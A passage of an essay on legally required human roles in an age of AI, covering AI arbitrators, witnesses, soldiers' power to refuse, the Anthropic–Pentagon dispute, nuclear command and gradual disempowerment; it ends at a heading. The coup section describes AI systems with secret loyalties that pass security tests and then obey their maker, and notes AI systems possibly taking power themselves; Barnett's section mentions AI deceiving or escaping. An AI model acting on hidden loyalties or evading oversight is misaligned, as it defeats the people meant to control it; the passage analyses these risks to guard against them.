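That threat also led Congress to take the decision away from them in 1963. Governments tolerate a strike less as it harms more people outside the dispute. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, and supervisors and military controllers kept many flights going. The dockworkers' strike in 2024 was short, and President Biden praised the eventual deal.

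Automation threatens this power as well as the jobs, because a fully automated terminal could go on unloading ships during a strike. Even remote control might weaken the union if employers could move the controls to another state and hire new workers there. The contract's bans therefore protect the union's ability to strike for the next contract. If a terminal operator breaks the rules on technology and refuses to acknowledge it, the union may withhold labour before the contract expires in 2030.

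## Judges, arbitrators and witnesses

When dockworkers and their employers can't agree on staffing for new technology, an arbitrator decides. In arbitration, the parties to a contract agree to obey a private decision-maker outside the courts. Because they choose the arbitrator, they could in principle choose software. Litigants in a public court can't, because the law determines who may judge them.

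### Who may decide a case

Article III of the US Constitution gives the federal judicial power to courts whose judges serve "during good Behaviour" and whose pay Congress can't reduce while they serve. Germany's Basic Law entrusts judicial power to judges. Courts would probably read both texts as requiring human judges, though neither says so, because rules about tenure and pay make little sense for software. Replacing federal judges with software would probably take a constitutional amendment, which three-quarters of the states must ratify, whereas Utah's officials could waive a prescribing rule by signing an agreement. Many lower tribunals exist only by ordinary statute, so legislatures could change them more easily, although litigants would still have a right to a fair hearing.

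*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) described Estonia as building a system to decide claims under €7,000. Estonia's justice ministry denied in 2022 that it had such a project.

These rules determine who issues a judgment but not who drafts it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider a software-generated score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. In 2025 two US federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to draft orders containing errors, and that the orders were issued before the usual review.

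Arbitration depends on consent instead. Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, US courts enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, asks whether this includes an agreement to let a machine decide. She thinks it questionable whether courts would enforce an award (an arbitrator's decision) that no human had signed off on.

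### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that runs arbitrations, still requires a human signature on awards. Its "AI arbitrator", launched in November 2025, handles two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone, without live witnesses. Both parties must agree to use it. Aceris Law, a law firm, reports that the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards.

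The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes four steps:

1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. The AI system summarises the submissions, and the parties check the summaries.
3. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record.
4. A human arbitrator trained by the AAA reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final award.

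The parties can correct a misunderstood claim at the second step, but they never see the draft, so only the arbitrator can catch bad reasoning before the award binds them. The AAA makes the arbitrator responsible for finding such mistakes, but its description of the process gives no minimum time for the review. Automation bias is also a risk, because the arbitrator starts from a finished draft.

In October 2025 the AAA said early tests had shown cases ending 20 to 25 percent sooner and costing at least 35 percent less. It has since given a more optimistic figure of 30 to 45 days for a case that would otherwise take 60 to 75, which is 40 to 50 percent less time. These figures come from the organisation selling the service, and they don't show how many parties have chosen it.

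The American Arbitration Association (AAA) also argues that faster cases could mean more work for its arbitrators, but that depends on how many more cases the speed attracts. Its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) promises to extend the system to other industries, other types of case and larger claims, which could bring in many more cases. According to Bloomberg Government, the AAA expects the new types of case to eventually include consumer and employment disputes.

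### When an arbitrator relies on AI without saying so

John LaPaglia brought consumer claims against Valve, which runs the video game store Steam, before a human AAA arbitrator. The arbitrator rejected them in January 2025, about two weeks after the final briefs. LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, arguing that the contract promised a neutral arbitrator who would give reasons and that this one had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, he alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned that he used ChatGPT for writing and wanted to finish before a trip.

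His other evidence was weaker. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) quotes the petition, which cited claims in the award that nobody had made during the case. One was that the games platform Roblox had succeeded with horror elements. LaPaglia called this untrue, but Roblox hosts many horror games made by its users. The arbitrator may have gone outside the record, but people can do that without AI. A law clerk also asked ChatGPT whether AI had written the paragraph, and ChatGPT answered that it probably had. Valve replied that LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration had recently been in trouble for citing cases that AI had invented.

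The judge dismissed the case in December 2025 without considering any of this. The dispute raised no question of federal law and did not involve more than $75,000, so her court had no power to hear it. State courts will probably have to decide most such challenges, because people are most willing to give small disputes to an AI system.

In April 2026, Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a dispute between a care home operator and a health authority, because the arbitrator had relied on legal authorities that AI had apparently made up. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports that the judge gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. Daily Jus' *No Delegation of Judgment* (2026) interprets the ruling as a finding that the arbitrator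 had delegated his power to decide by not checking the AI's reasoning. But Arbitration Matters' *Québec* stresses that the use of AI was not in itself the reason for annulment. If the citations had been real, the award might well have survived, even if the arbitrator had done no more of the thinking himself.

A US court might not have annulled the award. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg that US courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubted that an invented citation alone would be enough.

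From 1 January 2027, California will bar arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). An earlier draft of the bill also included an instruction to avoid delegating any task that could influence a decision. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 Proposes AI Regulations for Attorneys, Arbitrators* (2026) warned in January that the bill as it then stood would keep the AAA's AI arbitrator out of California cases.

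The final law omits that sentence, which suggests that legislators wanted to allow some help from AI. But weighing evidence and applying the law to it are surely parts of deciding a case, and the AAA's system does both before the human sees a draft. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) treats the system's legality under such laws as an open question. The AAA would have the better argument if its arbitrators often changed the result in the draft. Horton adds that federal arbitration law might override a state ban that went too far.

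### Would people accept an AI judge?

One common objection to AI judges is that the public would think them unfair and might then be less willing to obey the law. Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with Americans to test whether people would think AI judges unfair. In the first, in September 2020, 1,710 people each read a story about a man who was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail before a drugs trial, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether he could understand how the decision-maker had reached the result. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

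They rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower on average. The gap was not significantly larger for the prison sentence than for the camera. A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, found a gap of 0.58 points. A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 and an understandable decision by 0.30. Adding these averages together gives roughly the following comparison:

| Judge | Hearing and understandable decision | Rating compared with a human judge who offers neither |
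|---|---|---|
| Human | Neither | 0 |
| Human | Both | 0.58 higher |
| AI | Neither | 0.58 lower |
| AI | Both | About the same |

An AI judge could therefore seem as fair as a human judge only if the human offered less. If both gave John a hearing and an understandable decision, the original gap in perceived fairness would remain. But many human procedures are poor, and a defendant who gets two minutes with a hurried judge might rate a long hearing before a machine as fairer.

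The Nation (2026) argued that AI judges can't reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to your argument. The participants seem to have disagreed, since they rated the algorithm higher, too, when it held a hearing. But they were reading about John, and people might feel differently if a machine sent them to jail themselves.

Chen and colleagues also estimated why people preferred the human. Beliefs about accuracy explained about 29 percent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness 27 percent, while the feeling that John had a voice explained only 2 percent. The estimates depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the study's data. If the estimates are roughly right, the preference could fade as people learn that AI judges make fewer mistakes.

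A requirement for human judges that rested only on public acceptance could then disappear, or the state could satisfy the public with very little human involvement. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two more experiments, with 7,651 people in total, that added a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. This removed the fairness gap overall, even when the human barely looked at the case, but only reduced it among Black liberals. Public acceptance therefore gives a court little reason to make its judges read the files. The result also supports Green's claim that weak oversight can legitimise bad systems, a danger the paper calls "human-washing".

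Other reasons for keeping human judges would apply even if the public accepted automated ones. Tromans, in *Will AI 'Dumb Down' The Legal World?*, supports automating most legal work but would never automate judges, because people would have no control over those who built the system. An appeal to a human would answer part of this objection, but whoever maintained the software could still change thousands of future rulings with one update. A government that wants different rulings from human judges has to replace or intimidate them one by one, and secure tenure and pay make both harder.

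### Witnesses

A witness matters because she saw or heard what happened. An AI system could process every document about a car crash, and those documents could contain far more information than a woman waiting at the bus stop had, but the system didn't see the crash. A dashboard camera might have recorded it, but lawyers can't question a camera about what happened outside the frame.

AI can still spoil the woman's evidence. If she remembers a dark car and asks a chatbot to tidy up her statement, it might write "dark blue" because another witness said so in a document she uploaded. The court would then seem to have two people who saw a blue car, when it has only one. She may even come to remember the car as blue.

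The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, recommended in a report on 29 October 2026 that witnesses of fact declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements (Lewis Silkin, *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents*, 2026). AI generates substance if it produces or modifies any of the substance, even unintentionally. AI influences substance if it affects how someone selects, analyses, develops or evaluates that substance. The council compares both to coaching a witness, which is forbidden.

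The council treats people differently according to what they contribute:

| Who prepares the document | Proposed rule on AI |
|---|---|
| Witness of fact | Declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance |
| Expert witness | Declare any such use, with enough information for others to check it |
| Lawyer writing arguments | No declaration, but full responsibility for the content |

According to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026), the council considers lawyers' existing duties and the penalties for breaching them sufficient. The difference also makes practical sense because a judge can check a lawyer's argument against the statute and the evidence, whoever wrote it, but nobody can check a memory against the original event. The council's approach is lighter than Judge Rosenstengel's ban on AI during argument in her courtroom and SB 574, which makes California lawyers tell the court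 when they have used generative AI in a document.

Experts fall in between, because others can test their methods if they know what the methods were. In a recent English family case, an expert said she had used AI only for administration, but her report still contained the AI's comments, including one that described a version as more likely to survive cross-examination. The judge felt unable to give her evidence any significant weight.

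The word "influenced" may be too broad. Lewis Silkin points out that it could cover software that sorts a witness's interview notes into date order. The proposal singles out AI, although a lawyer's questions can also shape a memory. The proposed declaration would be hard to enforce, because a witness might discuss the crash with a chatbot at home weeks before meeting a lawyer. Cross-examination offers some protection, because a witness who never saw a blue car may struggle to describe it. The committee that writes the court rules must now decide whether to adopt the proposal.

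The requirement for a human is probably more secure for witnesses than for any other role in the legal system. But it doesn't make witnessing a profession, because people become witnesses by accident and parties generally may not pay them for what they say.

### Fewer cases for human judges

Human judges could keep all their legal powers and still decide a smaller share of disputes if people took more of them to AI-assisted arbitration. Construction companies may do so willingly, to save money. Consumers and employees often have less choice, because they accept an arbitration clause along with the rest of a company's standard terms. The American Arbitration Association now requires both sides to opt in to using an AI arbitrator. If it let companies get that consent through their standard terms, many customers would agree without noticing.

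If the loser refused to pay, the winner would still need a judge to enforce the award. But US federal law lets a judge set an award aside only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. A judge who thinks the arbitrator got the case wrong usually has to enforce the award anyway.

The number of cases in court might not fall, because AI also makes it cheaper to sue. If cheaper drafting increased the number of contract cases by half and courts lost 30 percent of them to arbitration, judges would still have 5 percent more contract cases than before. But the mix of cases would change, because criminal trials and disputes with people who never signed an arbitration agreement would stay in court, while routine contract disputes would be the first to leave. Arbitrators' awards are usually confidential and don't bind other arbitrators, so judges would have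 fewer chances to say publicly what the law of contract requires.

Legislators can stop companies from using arbitration agreements to keep people out of court. In 2022 Congress gave people who allege sexual assault or harassment the right to refuse arbitration, even if they had agreed to it before the dispute arose. Congress could give the same right to anyone whose employer or bank wants an AI system to draft the arbitration decision.

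## Soldiers and officers who can refuse orders

Rulers need soldiers and officials because an order has no effect until people carry it out. This need is more basic than a litigant's need for a judge, which exists because only a judge can give a ruling. Nobody pays soldiers and officials to refuse orders, but their ability to refuse limits what a ruler can do.

### Why seizing power takes many people

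Someone who tries to seize power unlawfully needs officers to pass on orders, soldiers to occupy the parliament, police to arrest opponents, and officials to keep the government running afterwards. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails.

Suppose a coup needs 20 army units and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 percent. Real units don't decide independently, because commanders watch one another before committing. One refusal can encourage others, but early obedience can convince doubters that resistance is hopeless.

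The law gives soldiers some support for refusing orders. Section 11 of Germany's Soldiers Act forbids German soldiers to follow an order if doing so would be a crime. In the United States, the *Manual for Courts-Martial* requires soldiers to obey only lawful orders, but a court may infer that an order was lawful unless it was patently illegal. An American soldier who refuses an order risks prison if a court later finds that it was lawful. The first orders in a coup may also look innocent, such as an order to guard a television station.

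### Moscow in 1991 and Beijing in 1989

On 18 August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. The next day they announced that they had taken power, and they sent tanks into Moscow. The group included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. Boris Yeltsin, whom Russians had elected president of their republic two months earlier, called the takeover illegal and stayed in the Russian parliament building, with thousands of supporters outside.

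The plotters planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit, which was to play the main role in the assault, refused to go ahead, and several army commanders stalled. On 21 August the defence minister ordered the troops out of Moscow, and the coup collapsed. Three men had died in a clash with armoured vehicles.

Some of these commanders may only have been waiting to see who would win, and all of them later had reason to exaggerate their defiance. But their refusals stopped the assault, even if some acted out of caution rather than principle.

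In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government replaced him, and a military court sentenced him to five years in prison. On the night of 3 June, his former army shot its way into Beijing from the west, alongside troops from other regions. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to several thousand.

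Xu was a single officer, and his superiors had two weeks to find someone who would obey. The plotters in Moscow had only hours, and several commanders hesitated at once. An elected president was also telling soldiers there that the orders were illegal, while China's leaders had already sidelined the Communist Party chief, who opposed using force.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

In their 2025 paper *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. They describe three ways in which it might happen:

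- Military or political leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- The people who build AI systems could give them secret loyalties. Military robots might pass every security test and then obey their maker during a coup.
- A few people could get exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or carry out cyberattacks, without needing human experts who might object.

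A president could begin replacing soldiers with AI lawfully. The president might automate logistics, then surveillance, then the units that guard the capital, and justify each step by its lower cost. Each step would leave fewer people in a position to refuse an unlawful order.

Unlike soldiers, AI systems can also be copies of one another. If all 20 units in the example ran on the same system, they would probably all respond the same way. If that system had the same 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 units obey would rise from 12 to 90 percent. If the units used four independently built systems and the coup needed all of them, the chance would be about 66 percent.

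The same arithmetic can favour AI. If developers could make a system that refused unlawful orders 99 percent of the time, there would be a 1 percent chance that all 20 units would obey. So replacing soldiers does not necessarily remove the check. Whether it does depends largely on who trains the system and who can retrain it.

Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards based on this reasoning. They say developers should train AI systems not to help with coups, even when the company's own executives ask, let auditors look for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. Governments should require military AI to obey the law, buy it from several suppliers, and make sure no single person directs enough of it to seize power. Legislatures would need their own technical staff to check all this.

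One objection is that soldiers were never a very good check on the abuse of power. They carry out most coups, and they obeyed orders to use force against protesters in Beijing in 1989. This is a reason to design military AI well, but it doesn't show that a leader who chose the design would want it to refuse his orders.

A second objection is that even an automated army would need people to repair it, fuel it and supply it with electricity, who could also refuse. But coup plotters may need to control only the capital for a few days, and mechanics who stop work after that may be too late.

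A commenter on the paper pointed out that a usurper without human soldiers would have to trust the AI to hand over the power it had seized. That might deter a cautious person, but the commenter concluded that a reckless person who tried anyway would make it much easier for AI systems to take power for themselves.

Perhaps the hardest objection to building AI systems that refuse unlawful orders is that they have to apply somebody's interpretation of the law. If the developer supplies it, a private company gains some control over an elected government's army, but if the government supplies it, the system may accept whatever the government calls lawful.

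### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designers to make sure that the people who use these weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force, but it does not require a human to approve each strike.

The 2012 version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive includes a procedure for approving such weapons, so it doesn't ban them. The Arms Control Association noted that neither version defines "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government called the word flexible and said that the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation.

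Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* sets out the three categories that the Pentagon uses. They differ in what the human does and in whether the weapon needs special approval:

| Type of weapon | What the human does | Does it need senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Chooses the targets | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches and can stop an attack | Yes, unless it defends bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles |
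| Autonomous | Activates the weapon | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment |

Where the directive requires senior approval, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the military fields it. They judge the weapon's design rather than any particular attack.

Suppose a commander sends 50 autonomous drones to destroy armoured vehicles in a certain area over the next two hours. The drones must stay within the time and area the commander intended, and must stop or ask for instructions if they can't. But the commander's single decision can lead to as many as 50 attacks. If 50 soldiers had to fire the weapons, each could refuse.

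The directive also covers only the Defense Department. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, law enforcement or border control. This would matter in a coup, since a leader might use armed police as well as the army.

The department can rewrite its own directive without asking Congress, although a 2023 law requires it to report changes. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The 2023 wording may no longer be current. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in a letter how the department would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement.

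### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic set its own limits on what the military could do with its AI system, Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses".

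The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic then agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

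Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026, but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

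The Pentagon holds that the military, not a company, should decide how to use what it buys. Acting attorney general Todd Blanche made a constitutional argument for this in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, saying that "operational control" belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department. Voters can remove a president but not Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. However, a contract that allows every lawful use lets the government decide what is lawful, and if the use is secret, the public may never learn how it decided.

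Anthropic challenged the decision under two statutes, and the courts disagreed:

- In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. One statute defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", which she found did not describe Anthropic. She also concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The department was free to choose another supplier, but not to impose these penalties.
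- In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two to one under a broader statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this one covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority decided that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation, even with good intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, in dissent, thought that the statute did not cover a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly.

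The two courts also emphasised different facts. Lin noted that the limits on military use were only contractual, and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude. The majority in Washington stressed the restrictions Anthropic trains into its models and feared that it might add more. That fear seems more reasonable for future versions, which Anthropic would still have to train, than for software the military already has.

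On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They warned that no company could promise to develop AI safely if the Pentagon could blacklist it for any safeguard the Pentagon disliked. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the administration urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the September ruling does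 not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

A supplier's refusal is more like a general's than a whole army's, because the supplier can be replaced. The department allowed 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that replacing it was inconvenient, but other companies could offer AI without the two restrictions. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude from being licensed for the restricted uses, but it did not prevent those uses.

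### Human control of nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the commitment, but it isn't a treaty, doesn't define human control, and includes no way to check whether either side complies.

A month later, Congress added a statement of policy to the annual defence law. Section 1638 says that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section sets no penalty for breaking this principle.

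Congress's wording protects more human roles than the Lima statement does. A US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. If software then passed on the order and launched the missiles, a human would still have made the decision, which would arguably satisfy the Lima commitment. Under Congress's policy, officers must also act before the missiles launch. They check that the order is genuine, and they could refuse one that was clearly illegal.

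Neither text clearly covers the stage before the decision, when someone tells the president that an attack is under way. The Defense Department's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* covered that stage by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. A later administration can change that policy without a vote in Congress.

### What Stanislav Petrov needed

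The warning stage mattered on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker near Moscow when satellite data indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

Petrov could not have launched a nuclear strike himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so we can't know that he prevented a war. But he did stop a false report from reaching them with his endorsement, and he could do this because he had time, independent information and authority.

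Petrov had a few minutes to think because a missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive. Suppose sensors take five minutes to detect and track a launch, and leaders need ten to decide and send an order. That leaves 15 minutes for someone like Petrov to check the warning. If the missile comes from a nearby submarine and takes 12 minutes, even the leaders don't have enough time, and a military planner would be tempted to remove the human check first.

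Speed also leaves less time to review ordinary strikes. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system called Lavender suggested in Gaza. The Israeli army denied relying on the system this way and said analysts had to check targets independently. If the officers were right, a human approved each target but had little time to find a reason to refuse.

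Petrov's second advantage was information that did not come from the satellites. He had learned to expect a real attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew the satellite system was new and unreliable, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. An AI system that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data into one warning would be faster, but an officer who saw only the result would have nothing to check it against.

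Independent sources sharply reduce false alarms. If satellites and radar each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated, both will give one on the same day about once in a million days. If the same software interprets both and makes the same mistake, joint false alarms could occur on nearly one day in 1,000. Separate displays for each sensor would help, but the officer would need time to read them, and automation bias might still lead him to trust the combined warning.

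Petrov's authority came from his post, because his superiors relied on the duty officer to judge the warning. Nothing happened automatically if he doubted it, so his doubt was enough to hold it up. Faster systems make it tempting to reverse this default, so that an attack goes ahead unless someone stops it in time. An unsure officer would then have to act quickly, and might have to justify himself to a court-martial later.

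Armies can preserve the conditions that let officers refuse orders by requiring explicit approval, keeping sensors separate and protecting officers who report doubts in good faith. But each measure adds delay, which a government will be reluctant to accept if it thinks its enemy hasn't accepted it too. Inspectors would find it much harder to verify how long another country's officers have to refuse an order than to count its missiles and silos.

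## Whether required roles preserve human agency

A ruler who needs soldiers has to keep them willing to obey. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures have likewise served people partly because they needed people to function. If AI removes that need, people could lose their influence even if every AI system does what its owner wants.

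### From being needed to being ignored

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. As the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
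4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread. A company that no longer needs workers can still spend its profits on lobbying.
6. If all the systems drift away from what people want, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

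People are both workers and customers. Pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of US GDP, and consumer spending about 70 percent. Most customers have money because an employer needs their work, so people who lost their wages would also lose influence over what companies produce.

States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments funded by oil need their citizens less and often listen to them less. Cultures also need audiences, so an ideology that ruined its believers used to run out of people to spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading it without them.

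All of this can happen without anyone planning it. A company that automates a department, or a ministry that automates its casework, may only want to save money or keep up with a rival.

The second step needs correcting because being needed does not by itself give people influence. Slave owners needed the people they enslaved and still denied them almost every right, so life can get very bad for people who are needed. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, understated this risk when he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Being needed protects people mainly when they can refuse to provide what others need, as striking dockworkers do, so the power to refuse matters more than the six steps imply.

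*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from history and offers no experiment or forecast that could test its argument. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. This is a fair point, because AI companies might have less money to invest if their customers lost their incomes. But oil companies have kept investing in countries where most people are poor, so widespread poverty would not necessarily stop investment in AI.

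### Law in place of need

A required role creates a legal need for people when there is no longer a practical one. A company may not need a lawyer to write its motion, but a federal court won't accept the motion without one.

Requiring humans in certain roles has an advantage over just paying people who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if a government paid everyone out of taxes on AI, citizens would depend on the government, but it would no longer depend on them. People who receive such payments have nothing to withhold, whereas a doctor or crane operator whom the law requires can still refuse to sign or to work.

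The weakness is that the legislators, regulators and courts that make these requirements are under the same pressures as everyone else. As AI improves, the same rule prevents larger savings, so its opponents have more reason to fight it. A rule that costs an industry $10,000 a year isn't worth lobbying against, but it becomes worth it if the cost grows to $10 billion a year.

Kulveit and colleagues still propose mandating human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI's autonomy in some fields, and restricting its ownership of assets and participation in markets. They would also tax AI revenue progressively and use some of the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors. But they expect companies to evade rules that sacrifice a lot of value, and they worry that countries without such rules would become the most powerful. They conclude that limits on AI's influence will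 "likely serve mostly as stopgaps".

Duvenaud, who is more pessimistic, told Wiblin that politicians will promise to keep humans in the loop but competition will prevent them from doing so. So far, Illinois and Arizona have passed laws that require professionals to do more than sign, while California's governor has twice vetoed bills requiring human operators for self-driving trucks. The laws that passed are still fairly cheap to obey, so their survival is weak evidence of what will happen when they become expensive.

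### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus more on the incentives of the people and organisations that control AI. They argue that states and companies invest in ordinary people because those people bring them taxes or profits and can threaten their hold on power. An organisation that gets its income from AI loses the first reason, and AI surveillance and weapons could remove the second.

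Drago and Laine model their argument on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse government and slower growth. The curse doesn't affect all these countries equally. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each was ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Yet by 2010 child mortality in Oman had fallen to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Drago and Laine cite research that attributes welfare spending in Oman and other Gulf monarchies partly to their rulers' fear of revolt, and they doubt that rulers with advanced AI would have the same fear.

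They also respond to people who expect teachers to keep their jobs because parents prefer human teachers. That preference won't pay for a school if the parents have no income and the state gains nothing from educating their children. Legal requirements have the same problem. A law requiring a human teacher in every classroom doesn't ensure that anyone builds classrooms, and Illinois's law on therapy doesn't pay for anyone's therapist.

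Drago and Laine think that better institutions would be unstable on their own, so they want developers to build technology that keeps people economically useful. People would then keep their leverage without a law to protect it. However, if computing can eventually do all important work, as Restrepo assumes, technology that makes people more productive may only delay the loss of that leverage.

### People with property but no work

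Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, replies that people don't have to be useful to be safe. Retired people live comfortably on savings and pensions. Any individual would lose a fight against the rest of society, but the law protects them. In the same way, people could own land, businesses and shares, and trade with AI systems that had different goals. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) also proposes giving AI systems legal freedoms, because a system that could pursue its goals openly would have less reason to deceive people or escape.

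Barnett and Duvenaud both use the example of the English aristocracy, which stopped running the country during the industrial revolution. Barnett points out that aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off as they lost power. Duvenaud believes they ended up slightly poorer, even though they had owned the land and had all the political connections.

People could become richer and less powerful at the same time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people own 90 percent of all capital and earn 5 percent a year on it, while AI systems own the rest and earn 10 percent. If both reinvest all their earnings, people will be about 11 times as rich after 50 years, but their share of capital will have fallen to 47 percent. After 100 years, they will be about 130 times as rich and own 8 percent of capital.

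If AI companies outbid people for land and energy, people's money would buy less. That would weaken an argument Barnett could reasonably make, that people who are 130 times richer have little to complain about. Duvenaud expects the dangerous stage to come with this kind of scarcity, although he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep collecting a small income forever.

The harder question for Barnett is who would enforce people's property rights. Retired people can rely on judges and police officers who expect to grow old themselves, and on politicians who want their votes. If AI systems did those jobs, owners would depend on whoever controlled the systems. AI-run companies might want strong property rights for their own protection, but many societies have protected some owners while taking land from others. Barnett's solution therefore probably still needs some roles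 reserved for humans, especially those of judges and soldiers.

### Supervising machines for a living

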